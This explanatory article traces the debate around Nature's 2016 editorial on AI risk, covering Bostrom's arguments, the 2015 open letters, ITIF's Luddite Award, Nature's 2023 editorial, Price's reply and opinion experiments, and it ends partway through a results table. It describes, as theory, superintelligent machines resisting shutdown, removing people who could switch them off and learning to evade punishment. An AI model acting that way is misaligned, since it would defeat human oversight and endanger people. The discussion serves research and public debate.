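# Nature's 2016 editorial "Anticipating artificial intelligence" and the dispute over existential risk

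## The argument over AI's dangers in spring 2016

"Anticipating artificial intelligence" is an unsigned editorial on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) that the scientific journal *Nature* published in April 2016, in volume 532. *Nature*'s editors were responding to a mock prize that a think tank in Washington had awarded that January to people who warned of an AI catastrophe, calling them the worst enemies of innovation of 2015. The editors objected to dismissing all concern about AI as fear of that one scenario. People still disagree about how seriously to take the possibility that AI ends or ruins humanity's future, and about whether taking it seriously helps or hurts the effort against the harms that AI does now. The journal returned to the subject in June 2023 with a second editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which makes a different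 argument.

### Existential risk and Bostrom's book

The usual definition of existential risk comes from *Existential Risks*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002). Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly, and called a risk existential only if it threatens everyone and allows no recovery. The outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but would not count, because humanity could recover from it. Bostrom also listed ways in which humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly from most to least likely in his view. A badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability, came fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living.

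Immediate risks are the harms that AI already causes or could soon cause, such as surveillance, job loss and bias. Most versions of the argument link present AI to existential risk through self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, possibly faster than people can oversee. Writers at the time often called the runaway form of this an "intelligence explosion". In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, a magazine article from that spring, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2016) explained that if we are clever enough to build a machine cleverer than ourselves, that machine should be able to build something cleverer still, and so on.

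Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought this reasoning to a wide public. The danger he described does not depend on machines turning evil. He had already argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and keeping their final goals unchanged. His best-known illustration is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He said in the interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014) that such a machine might get rid of people because they could switch it off, and might use the atoms in their bodies to make more paperclips. The argument about goals concerns what is possible, not how likely engineers are to build such a machine or when they might do so. Bostrom's own answer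 about the date was "Nobody knows".

### The two open letters of 2015

After the book came out, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, none of them AI researchers, publicly warned about superintelligent AI. AI researchers' first collective statement was an open letter that came out of a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where about 70 people met for three days from 2 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), one of the conference's organisers, announced the letter on 11 January in Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). The University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) described FLI as a volunteer organisation trying to lessen existential risks.

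*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, recommended more research into making AI systems robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document set out research topics that ranged across economics, law, philosophy and computer security. The signatories did not ask for a ban, a pause or a regulator. The words "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the letter itself, and its most ominous phrase is probably "potential pitfalls". This mildness is surely part of the reason why people with such different views could sign. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, both sceptics about machine takeover, signed alongside Bostrom, Musk and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind.

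The organisers worried mostly about near-term risks. The news agency AFP, in *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), highlighted weapons that might kill indiscriminately, liability for driverless cars, and the loss of control over systems that no longer follow human wishes. An account from CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, added the automation of jobs and described human-level AI as "decades away, or possibly even centuries".

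Press coverage gave a rather different impression. Statt's story for the technology site CNET, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015), began with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that could enslave humanity, although he conceded in the same sentence that it was decades off. The BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* was calmer below the headline and mentioned unemployment among the short-term concerns. The signatories wanted more research, however, and had not pledged to rein anything in. The BBC also quoted Hawking's warning, from an interview the month before, that an AI in charge of its own development "would take off on its own".

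The sharpest complaint about this coverage came from Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), whose reporter called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and interviewed two people behind it. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the text, said that a takeover by superintelligent machines was "not that big of a worry for us" and that one aim had been to calm the press. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of FLI, was alarmed that journalists had written about almost nothing else. The reporter then added an update because Musk had just promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, with FLI to hand out the grants, and had spoken of scenarios from which civilisation does not recover. The reporter admitted that he might have underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. The headlines misdescribed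 the letter, but they were not wildly wrong about what worried some of its sponsors.

FLI's second letter of the year was blunter and had a narrower subject. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had the idea for it, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). The organisers announced it on 28 July at the opening of an international AI conference. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". This would include an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description, but not a cruise missile or a drone whose human pilot makes every targeting decision.

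The signatories' main argument was that autonomous weapons would be cheap. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials, so if one major military power pressed ahead, others would follow, factories would mass-produce the weapons, and terrorists and dictators would eventually buy them on the black market. The signatories thought such weapons feasible "within years, not decades". They also feared that if a few AI researchers built weapons, which most did not want to do, the public would turn against the field. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". By an early count from the Future of Life Institute (2015), 20,171 people had signed, including 2,981 AI and robotics researchers. Their argument concerns what people would do with technology that was nearly ready, not the dangers of self-improving machines.

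### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, gave an annual Luddite Award, named after Ned Ludd, the Englishman whose followers smashed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century. On 21 December 2015 ITIF (2015) published ten nominees for what it called neo-Luddism and invited the public to vote for the worst. The nominees included "alarmists" who tout an AI apocalypse, and ITIF named Musk and Hawking among them. Another nomination went to people who sought a ban on "killer robots", including Hawking again and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

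The other eight entries included the paper industry for opposing electronic labels, the state of Wyoming for outlawing citizen science, and a campaign group for fighting genetically improved food. Several states had made the list by limiting automatic licence plate readers, a form of surveillance. The list put fear of superintelligence alongside worries about ordinary, present uses of technology.

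The alarmists won in January 2016 with 27 percent of the vote after a month of voting. ITIF didn't say how many people voted, and anyone could take part, so the figure is poor evidence of what the public thought. ITIF argued that alarm about AI distracts people from its enormous benefits, and that panic could hold AI back by discouraging public and private investment. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, said that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and the public, which reduces support for research and adoption and deprives the country of productivity, jobs and higher wages. He did not think that Musk or Hawking were really Luddites, and he remarked that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk did, including in research to make it safe.

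ITIF argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from AI's benefits, not from its other harms. The second complaint would have been odd coming from ITIF, since it had nominated some of the people who were trying to limit those harms.

The announcement contains no evidence that warnings had reduced funding for AI research, and events in 2015 suggested the opposite. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied within three days of the nominations that the year had brought "major growth in funding, research and discussion" on safe and beneficial AI. (Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was a founder of FLI.) They found it "rather bizarre" to call the people behind this work enemies of AI. Their reply is a fair answer to the label, but growth in funding for safety research does not quite settle whether fear might one day reduce funding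 for AI in general. Another critic, in ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, held that AI escaping human control was at least a plausible hazard, and added that ITIF's awards had so far attracted little notice.

The coverage they did attract was not always accurate. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, reported the result for the *Independent* on 19 January. He counted the signatories of the weapons letter among the winners, although ITIF had listed the weapons campaigners as a separate nominee. He also wrote, wrongly, that their letter had warned of a superintelligence turning on its creators. This second mistake is a small example of what *Nature*'s editors would object to in April, when talk of a robot apocalypse obscures a practical proposal about existing technology.

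### Sceptical researchers and AlphaGo

Most AI researchers in early 2016 were not alarmists and had little interest in the dispute. When Bostrom spoke at a large AI conference in Phoenix that year, Conitzer, who was there, saw colleagues complain on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom undeserved credibility. Etzioni got a laugh by pointing out that the talk contained no data, though he granted that this was in the nature of the problem. Tom Dietterich, president of the field's main scientific association, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiment could test the idea.

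Conitzer traced this reserve to the field's history. Early successes had led to grand promises, the methods failed on real problems, and funders withdrew. This cycle, which researchers call an "AI winter", happened more than once. After researchers regained their respectability, they avoided anything that looked like hype. This history also bears on ITIF's second reason. AI research had lost its funding before, but by Conitzer's account the cause was disappointment after overpromising, and fear of the technology had little to do with it.

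The scepticism also had a technical basis. Programs had beaten human champions at chess with special-purpose techniques that were of little use for anything else, so these victories seemed to leave the hard part of intelligence unsolved. Then, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, at the board game Go by four games to one in Seoul. The techniques that worked for chess had largely failed on Go. AlphaGo had learned the game from the play of human experts and then from millions of games against itself, as Rosen described in *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go*.

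The result surprised even the people who built the program. In the second game AlphaGo made a move that DeepMind estimated a human player would choose once in 10,000 times. The program's use of deep learning, the family of methods behind recent advances in speech and image recognition, mattered more to the argument about risk. The same general approach was now working on problems that had each needed a separate technique before. Conitzer noted that most researchers had earlier dismissed this line of work, and concluded that forecasts about AI can be far off "even in the very short term". That conclusion gave both sceptics and alarmists reason to be less confident.

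But AlphaGo could only play Go. DeepMind conceded, in an account Google published after the match, that a machine able to learn the full range of human intellectual tasks was still a long way off. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, but this was not the kind of self-improvement that worried Bostrom, because the program only got better at one game, with rules and a goal its makers had fixed, and did not design a successor. The match was good evidence that AI could progress faster than experts expected, but it provided almost no evidence about whether people could control a far more capable system.

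### What *Nature* had already printed

*Nature* had published both sides of the argument in the year before its editorial. In May 2015 it ran *Robotics: Ethics of artificial intelligence* (2015), in which four leading researchers described their concerns about the "societal risks from intelligent machines" and proposed ways to reduce those risks.

In October 2015, however, *Nature* published a review by Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, who argued against fear of the singularity, the supposed moment at which machines surpass human abilities. In *Robotics: Countering singularity sensationalism*, Goldberg (2015) reviewed three books on people and robots and compared this fear to the panic over Chinese immigrants in the United States in the late nineteenth century. On the technical side, he argued that progress is much less steady than enthusiasts claim. Robots manage precise spot welding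 easily but still cannot reliably clear a dinner table, because friction and collisions are so hard to compute.

Goldberg had also given both of ITIF's reasons two months earlier. "Alarmist writing may hasten the next slump", he wrote, meaning a slump in research funding, and it may distract attention from a more realistic prospect, in which varied groups of people and machines solve problems together. His funding argument is somewhat better than ITIF's because he related it to real past cycles of enthusiasm and disappointment. He was sceptical about nearer risks too. One of the books under review predicted that AI and robots would soon eliminate most jobs, and Goldberg called its evidence "extremely sketchy". His review in *Nature*, like ITIF's list of nominees, therefore treated an immediate risk much like the singularity.

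## What the editorial said and how it was received

*Nature*'s editors sided with the people ITIF had mocked, although most of their editorial had little to do with superintelligence. The most useful contemporary account is *Artificial concerns?* (Symons, 2016), a news item that the bioethics newsletter BioEdge published on 30 April 2016, in the same week as the editorial. Symons summarized the editorial and quoted three passages and a few shorter phrases. This report relies on his account for the editors' argument, so it may omit other points they made.

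### The argument in the quoted passages

According to Symons, the editors criticised ITIF's "fanciful futurism" and defended "legitimate concerns" about AI. He quoted only these phrases, without their context, so it is hard to tell what the editors found fanciful. "Fanciful futurism" is a slightly odd description of a prize that made fun of other people's forecasts. Perhaps they meant ITIF's confidence in AI's enormous benefits, but this is a guess.

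The passage on runaway machines is clearer. The editors wrote that machines that outperform people at everything "could self-improve beyond our control" and that "their interests might not align with ours", which roughly summarizes Bostrom's argument. They called this an "extreme scenario, which cannot be discounted", and said it gets most of the popular attention, but objected that "it is misleading to dismiss all concerns as worried about this".

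The editors were also concerned about surveillance. They wrote that the internet had helped police and intelligence agencies watch people on a massive scale, harming privacy and political dissent, and that hardly anyone had seen this coming. They thought AI could extend the reach and power of such monitoring. This could happen without superintelligence. The history of the internet is also a precedent for a false negative, or wrongly dismissing a real danger. But it is only suggestive, because the editors picked a technology whose harms people had missed. ITIF had picked the opposite kind of example when it named its prize after the loom-breakers, whose fears it regarded as mistaken.

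The editors relied on expert opinion about jobs. Many experts worried that AI and robots were about to replace "repetitive but skilled jobs", and the editors thought the prospect of permanent mass unemployment "perhaps all too real", along with growing inequality that would hit hardest "along lines of class, race and gender". That last phrase refers to who loses work and income, not to biased algorithms, which the quoted passages don't mention. In the quoted sentences, the editors don't answer Goldberg's doubts about mass job loss, which *Nature* had printed six months earlier.

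Symons ended by saying that universities were losing young talent to companies. He put this in his own words, so he was probably paraphrasing the editors, though the point could be his own. Of the effects of AI in his account, it is the mildest and the only one people were already feeling.

Symons read the editorial as a "scathing" critique of ITIF and a defence of Musk and Hawking, but the sentences he quoted are milder. Only one of the three long passages deals with the scenario that had led ITIF to target the two men, and the editors defend it only by saying that nobody can rule it out.

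### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who complains about the attention given to the extreme scenario could mean that it obscures other risks, that immediate risks deserve priority, or that talk of extinction does harm. A person can hold any one of these views without the others. For example, a newspaper reader could think that robot stories crowd out news about surveillance and still consider extinction the bigger problem. A government could spend nearly all of its AI safety budget on immediate risks without believing that warnings about extinction have harmed anyone.

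The quoted passages support one form of the claim about hiding. The editors wrote that the scenario gets most of the popular attention and that it is misleading to treat every other concern as a version of it. People who dismiss those concerns make this mistake when, for example, they hear a worry about police use of AI, take it for a worry about killer robots, and stop listening. Musk and Hawking may have made the mistake easier by being so quotable, but in these passages the editors did not ask them to stop talking about the scenario.

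The quoted passages give no figures to show that most popular attention went to the extreme scenario. The press coverage of the 2015 open letters fits the editors' claim. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Spring Newsletter 2016* (2016) reports a British Science Association finding that fits it less well. Sixty percent of the public feared that AI would take over their jobs, so that risk was already widely recognized. The claim and the finding could both be true, because headline writers and the public may care about different things.

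In these passages, the editors never said that immediate risks deserve priority. They came closest when they wrote that runaway machines "cannot be discounted" but that mass unemployment is "perhaps all too real". This suggests they thought job loss was more likely, but ranking the risks would also require judging how bad each outcome would be and what anyone could do about it.

In 2016 the claim that talk of extinction does harm came from ITIF, which the editors were criticizing and which feared for investment in AI. The passages also do not contain that claim. *Nature*'s editors made a different version of it only in 2023, when they called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. That editorial is quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risk in public debate.

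### Whether the argument ranks the risks

The reasoning that the editors attacked goes roughly like this:

1. Warnings about AI are warnings about machines that escape human control.
2. Such machines are a fantasy.
3. Therefore people can ignore warnings about AI.

The editors rejected both premises, but their argument only required them to deny that all the warnings concern runaway machines. A reader who is certain that superintelligence is impossible still has to consider surveillance and job loss on their merits. The argument's best feature is that it does not depend on anyone's forecast about superintelligence.

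It is less clear that the argument applies to ITIF. The think tank had nominated the AI alarmists separately from the weapons campaigners and the opponents of licence plate readers. It thought all these people were wrong, but not that they were all afraid of the same thing. The editors' objection better fits the *Independent*'s muddled report of the award.

Two months after the editorial, ITIF's president again treated the concerns separately. In *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Atkinson (2016) rejected fears about jobs, human skills, privacy, bias and extermination in turn, without mentioning *Nature* in his executive summary. He dismissed the fear of extermination by writing that we would be "lucky if smart machines become smart enough to make us a sandwich". He expected AI to have no effect on total employment. He argued that most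 AI does one narrow thing, and that firms that save on labour pass the savings on in lower prices or higher wages, so people spend more on other goods and services, which creates jobs. He called privacy a policy question, because Congress can forbid agencies to collect data and the courts can enforce the ban.

A sceptic who argues like this does not make the error the editors described. The two sides then have to argue about each risk separately, and the quoted passages provide little material for that. The editors' privacy example has some force, since mass surveillance grew in the internet age with legislatures and courts already in place.

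The internet example also counts against the weakest part of Atkinson's case. He wrote that even if people could build machines with human-level intelligence, the machines would stay under control, because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe". But builders can only hold back from dangers they recognise, and by the editors' account few of the people who built the internet foresaw the surveillance. Atkinson also wanted governments to address risks "if and when they arise" instead of slowing the technology. That policy is sensible for harms that people can undo but poor for existential risk, which by definition allows no recovery.

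The editors give little reason to take the extreme scenario seriously. Saying that it "cannot be discounted" is a weak claim, since people can rule out very little about future technology. The phrase also gives no basis for comparing the scenario with surveillance or unemployment. Ranking these concerns requires another premise, and the ranking depends heavily on which premise is added.

If the worst risk is the one with the greatest expected loss (its probability multiplied by the size of the harm), extinction would probably rank above unemployment. There were about 7.4 billion people in 2016, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction comes to 7.4 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but any other figure from 2016 would have been little better. If people should instead begin with the harms they understand well enough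 to reduce, surveillance and job loss would come ahead of extinction, because no superintelligence existed to study. In the quoted passages, the editors chose neither premise. Their reason for not dismissing any of these risks is compatible with almost any order of priority among them.

### How people worried about existential risk responded

The editorial gave people who worked on existential risk from AI some support from one of the world's best-known scientific journals, but they seem to have published no reply to it. The May 2016 news list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does technical research on the safety of advanced AI, included the philosopher Peter Singer's views on catastrophic AI risk and the White House's plans for public workshops on AI, but not the editorial. In June MIRI (2016) linked to three explanations of why people should worry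 about advanced AI, including one by Stuart Russell in *Scientific American*, but again not to the editorial. The Future of Life Institute's spring newsletter also left it out.

This is weak evidence, because such lists are short and selective, and their compilers may have thought the editorial contained nothing new for readers who already knew Bostrom's book.

These organisations answered sceptics mainly by defending the extreme scenario. Conn (2016) replied to two articles in the online magazine *Slate* with *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, published on FLI's website on 26 April, the same week as the editorial. In one of the articles, Michael Chorost had argued for letting AI evolve without interference from safety researchers. He reasoned that a machine without feelings cannot want anything, including to fight us, and that a machine with wants would develop a moral sense because humans would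 punish it for behaving badly.

Conn replied that feelings are irrelevant. AlphaGo wins at Go without wanting to, because its makers programmed it to win. A robot instructed to reach a destination will find a way round an obstacle without caring whether it arrives. A clever machine might also respond to punishment by learning not to get caught, as children do. Conn's reply seems right, and it refutes Chorost's argument about feelings.

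Her reply was weaker when Chorost objected that a superintelligence would need time and resources to invent destructive technologies. She answered that it might do this without our noticing, wrote "We don't know" about how, and treated this ignorance as a reason for research. Her argument is close to *Nature*'s "cannot be discounted" and has the same limit, because ignorance is a good reason to investigate a danger but not a guide to how much to spend on it compared with better-understood dangers.

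In the other *Slate* article, Adam Elkus asked which humans should decide the values that machines obey, a question closer to the editors' concern with class, race and gender. He accused Russell of ignoring it in favour of the technical problem. Conn rightly pointed out that Russell raises both questions in his talks, and that in a lecture at CERN that January he had described it as a difficulty that "values differ across individuals and cultures". Elkus's question remains open, however. Russell hoped that machines would learn from the whole human race as far as possible, but that does not settle what a machine should do when people disagree.

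Conn also worried that a line of research would become harder to fund if the public developed a distaste for it. ITIF had made much the same argument about alarmism in January. Each side accused the other of frightening funders away, and neither gave figures.

Etzioni, who had joked in Phoenix about the lack of data in Bostrom's talk, later surveyed researchers about when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 researchers responded, 41 percent of those he asked. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent said never. Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and he concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

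That November, Russell and the Yale political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They objected that Etzioni's survey had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he was certainly worried. Bostrom had written explicitly that his argument did not depend on an imminent breakthrough. By Etzioni's logic, they added, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They are right about the survey. The quarter who answered "never" presumably saw no threat from superintelligence, but the other three quarters' answers don't show whether they saw one.

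Dafoe and Russell preferred to cite Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, but that evidence also has a problem. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. This figure combines outcomes that are "on balance bad" with existential catastrophe, so it could include researchers who feared only mass unemployment.

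Dafoe and Russell argued for starting early because nobody could predict what a machine more intelligent than its designers would do, and the results of switching it on might be irreversible. The quoted passages from *Nature* don't include this reason. Dafoe and Russell also responded to a complaint, made by both Etzioni and ITIF, that pessimists forget AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. They compared it to telling nuclear engineers who study meltdowns that they are forgetting about cheap electricity. This is a good answer, because a technology's benefits don't make its accidents less likely. But nuclear engineers have reactors to study, and in 2016 nobody knew what design a superintelligent machine would have.

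Dafoe and Russell gave their own example of an expert wrongly dismissing a possibility. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Like the editors' example of the internet, this is a single case chosen because it suited the writers' argument. It shows that a confident expert can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show that Etzioni was wrong.

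Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and repeated that scientists should assess statements about AI risk using data. He wrote "time will tell" about their remaining differences. He did not address the objection that his survey had no question about risk. Neither he nor his two critics mentioned surveillance or jobs in this exchange.

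## Nature's 2023 editorial and the claim that talk of extinction distracts

In October 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo complained in *Nature* that debates about superintelligence neglected the AI already in use. Crawford was a researcher at Microsoft, and Calo was a law professor who had supported the open letter on beneficial AI. According to the line that introduces their article, *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), fears about AI's future are "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". This is an early version of the distraction claim, which is that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention or resources for immediate risks.

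Crawford and Calo pointed out that courts, hospitals and employers already used AI, and that nobody had agreed on how to measure its effects on people over time. ProPublica had found that software many judges used to predict reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Another program, which predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications, recommended that doctors send people with asthma home, although they were at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the program's training records of people who needed further care. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study hospital rules and insurance policies as well as code, and asked governments, foundations and companies to pay for much more of this work.

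They offered far less evidence of distraction. They wrote that thought experiments had dominated public debate for several years, and they objected to puzzles about whom a driverless car should kill as well as to the robot apocalypse. But they gave no example of a researcher or funder who had turned away from courtroom software because of fears about superintelligence. They also noted that many researchers who rejected the singularity still supported putting barely tested systems into public institutions. This counts against their claim, because fear of superintelligence can't have caused those researchers to overlook the risks.

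The claim predated October. Earlier that year the philosopher Luciano Floridi had called concern about superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting", and Crawford had written in the *New York Times* that for people who already faced bias "the threats are here". Robert Hart quoted both in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) and replied that nobody had offered evidence of a distraction. He suspected the reverse, citing a new Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence that owed its $13 million largely to the work of a sister centre on existential risk. A single grant proves little, though the other side had given no examples.

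### The editorial of June 2023

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature*'s editors responded in June with "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They complained of "doomsday talk dominating debates about AI" and gave two reasons for thinking it harmful. The AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies AI's social consequences, reposted the passage on its website.

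One reason is that if governments picture AI as an all-powerful machine, each will want to develop and control it before its rivals do. The editors thought this helped technology companies, because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They added that an arms race in military AI had already begun and could cause a more familiar kind of catastrophe.

The editors also argued that talk of extinction lets a uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and rules and leaves out other communities. Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's director, told them that the industry's letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

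Nature's 2016 editorial said that the extreme scenario "cannot be discounted". The 2023 editorial wrote of "fearmongering" and "a magician's sleight of hand", and contrasted stories about existential risk with "actual risks". The tone probably changed partly because industry executives were giving the warnings in 2023, whereas in 2016 an industry-friendly think tank was mocking the people who gave them.

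*Nature*'s editors complained that alarm about AI attracted investors, whereas ITIF had complained that it would frighten them away. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the editors' reasoning step by step and found no evidence that talk of extinction had attracted investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT explained both the investment and the alarm. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he is not a neutral judge, but the explanation is plausible.

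They were less convincing about influence. They pointed out that academics, politicians and charities had signed the statement too, and that executives dominate policy debates in many industries without any talk of extinction. Both points are true, but the statement could still have given the executives extra influence. AI executives met President Biden in the summer of 2023 and made voluntary promises, which Alex Hanna and Emily Bender called toothless in a Scientific American essay that year. We would expect that sequence if the editors were right, but companies have also offered voluntary promises in place of laws for more ordinary reasons.

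It is also unclear whether talk of extinction suited the companies. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. A Google vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, helped write one of the most careful statements of the distraction claim. Companies disagreed about which risks to stress, and a company that wants to avoid rules on advanced models has its own reason to call talk of extinction a distraction.

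*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in 2023 by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes this case carefully. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Making extinction a global priority must therefore take attention and effort from other problems. Measures against extinction can also make other problems worse. Limits on publishing AI models might prevent a dangerous system from spreading, but they could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Richards and his colleagues did not want research on existential risk from AI to stop, but they denied that the risk belonged beside pandemics and nuclear war.

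Their premise that attention is limited is surely right, but only evidence can show whether talk of extinction takes attention from problems such as biased software. An hour that a legislator spends on extinction might otherwise have gone to biased software, or to fisheries. It might also make the legislator more interested in AI generally, and so in biased software too.

### Price's reply

The best-known reply to the editorial addresses the risk itself rather than the claim that talking about it distracts. In *Nature and the Machines* (July 2023), Price and Connelly called the editors' dismissal "inappropriate and irresponsible" and urged them to reconsider. Matthew Connelly, a historian, directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Huw Price, a philosopher, had been its academic director. Price published a longer version alone in 2024 as *Big bang, low bar*.

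The title is his slogan for a rule of safety: the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because an unnecessary test does far less harm than sending someone home with a heart attack. Criminal courts demand strong proof of guilt because they most want to avoid convicting an innocent person. How much proof we should demand depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

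Price and Connelly used air travel to suggest how small the acceptable risk from AI should be. Airlines make about 100,000 commercial flights a day, or 36.5 million a year. Three serious accidents a year would be one in about 12 million flights, which they rounded to one in 10 million. They called this a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. The bound is lenient, since a plane crash kills hundreds of people at most, while a one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths.

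The airline figure is a risk per flight, but Price and Connelly did not say what corresponds to a flight in AI. If it is a year, their bound would allow a risk of about one in 100,000 over a century, a hundred times more than if it is the whole development of the technology. This difference matters little if the risk is anywhere near what many researchers have estimated. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction, which is 500,000 times the bound.

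In the 2024 version, Price addressed an objection known as Pascal's mugging. The objection is that if a tiny probability of a huge disaster justifies precautions, anyone can block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome, however far-fetched. Price agreed that this is a reasonable worry in general, and said that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. But he thought the objection irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that experts claim are "very far from tiny".

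This answer depends on the experts' estimates having some value. Price admitted that they are imprecise and contested, but held that decision-makers have nothing better to go on. Richards and colleagues, who made a similar objection using Pascal's original wager, thought extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" and objected that an infinite loss outweighs every other consideration. Price's calculation doesn't use infinite values, however, and "extremely unlikely" is not obviously below his bound. A risk of one in a thousand would be 10,000 times that bound. The runaway machines I.J. Good imagined may be much less likely than one in a thousand, but that claim needs an argument, and *Nature*'s editors had not given one.

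Price's rule is a good reason not to dismiss existential risk, but it hardly weakens the editors' argument about company influence. He quoted their remark that fear of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms, and treated it as an attack on the scientists' motives. The remark is also a claim about effects, which could be true even if the danger is real and every scientist who warns of it is sincere. Executives could use a real danger to win public money or to exclude critics from discussions.

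Price's main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers who wanted to launch overruled them. Price's lesson is to listen to the engineers and to be wary of people with interests at stake. This is hard to apply to the AI warnings of 2023, because some of them came from people running the companies that were still developing it.

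### What extinction headlines do to opinion

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses, then ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

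One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

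People rated immediate risks well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and about the same for impact. The extinction headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were true of individual readers, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate risks. Mostly they didn't:

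| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate risks | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

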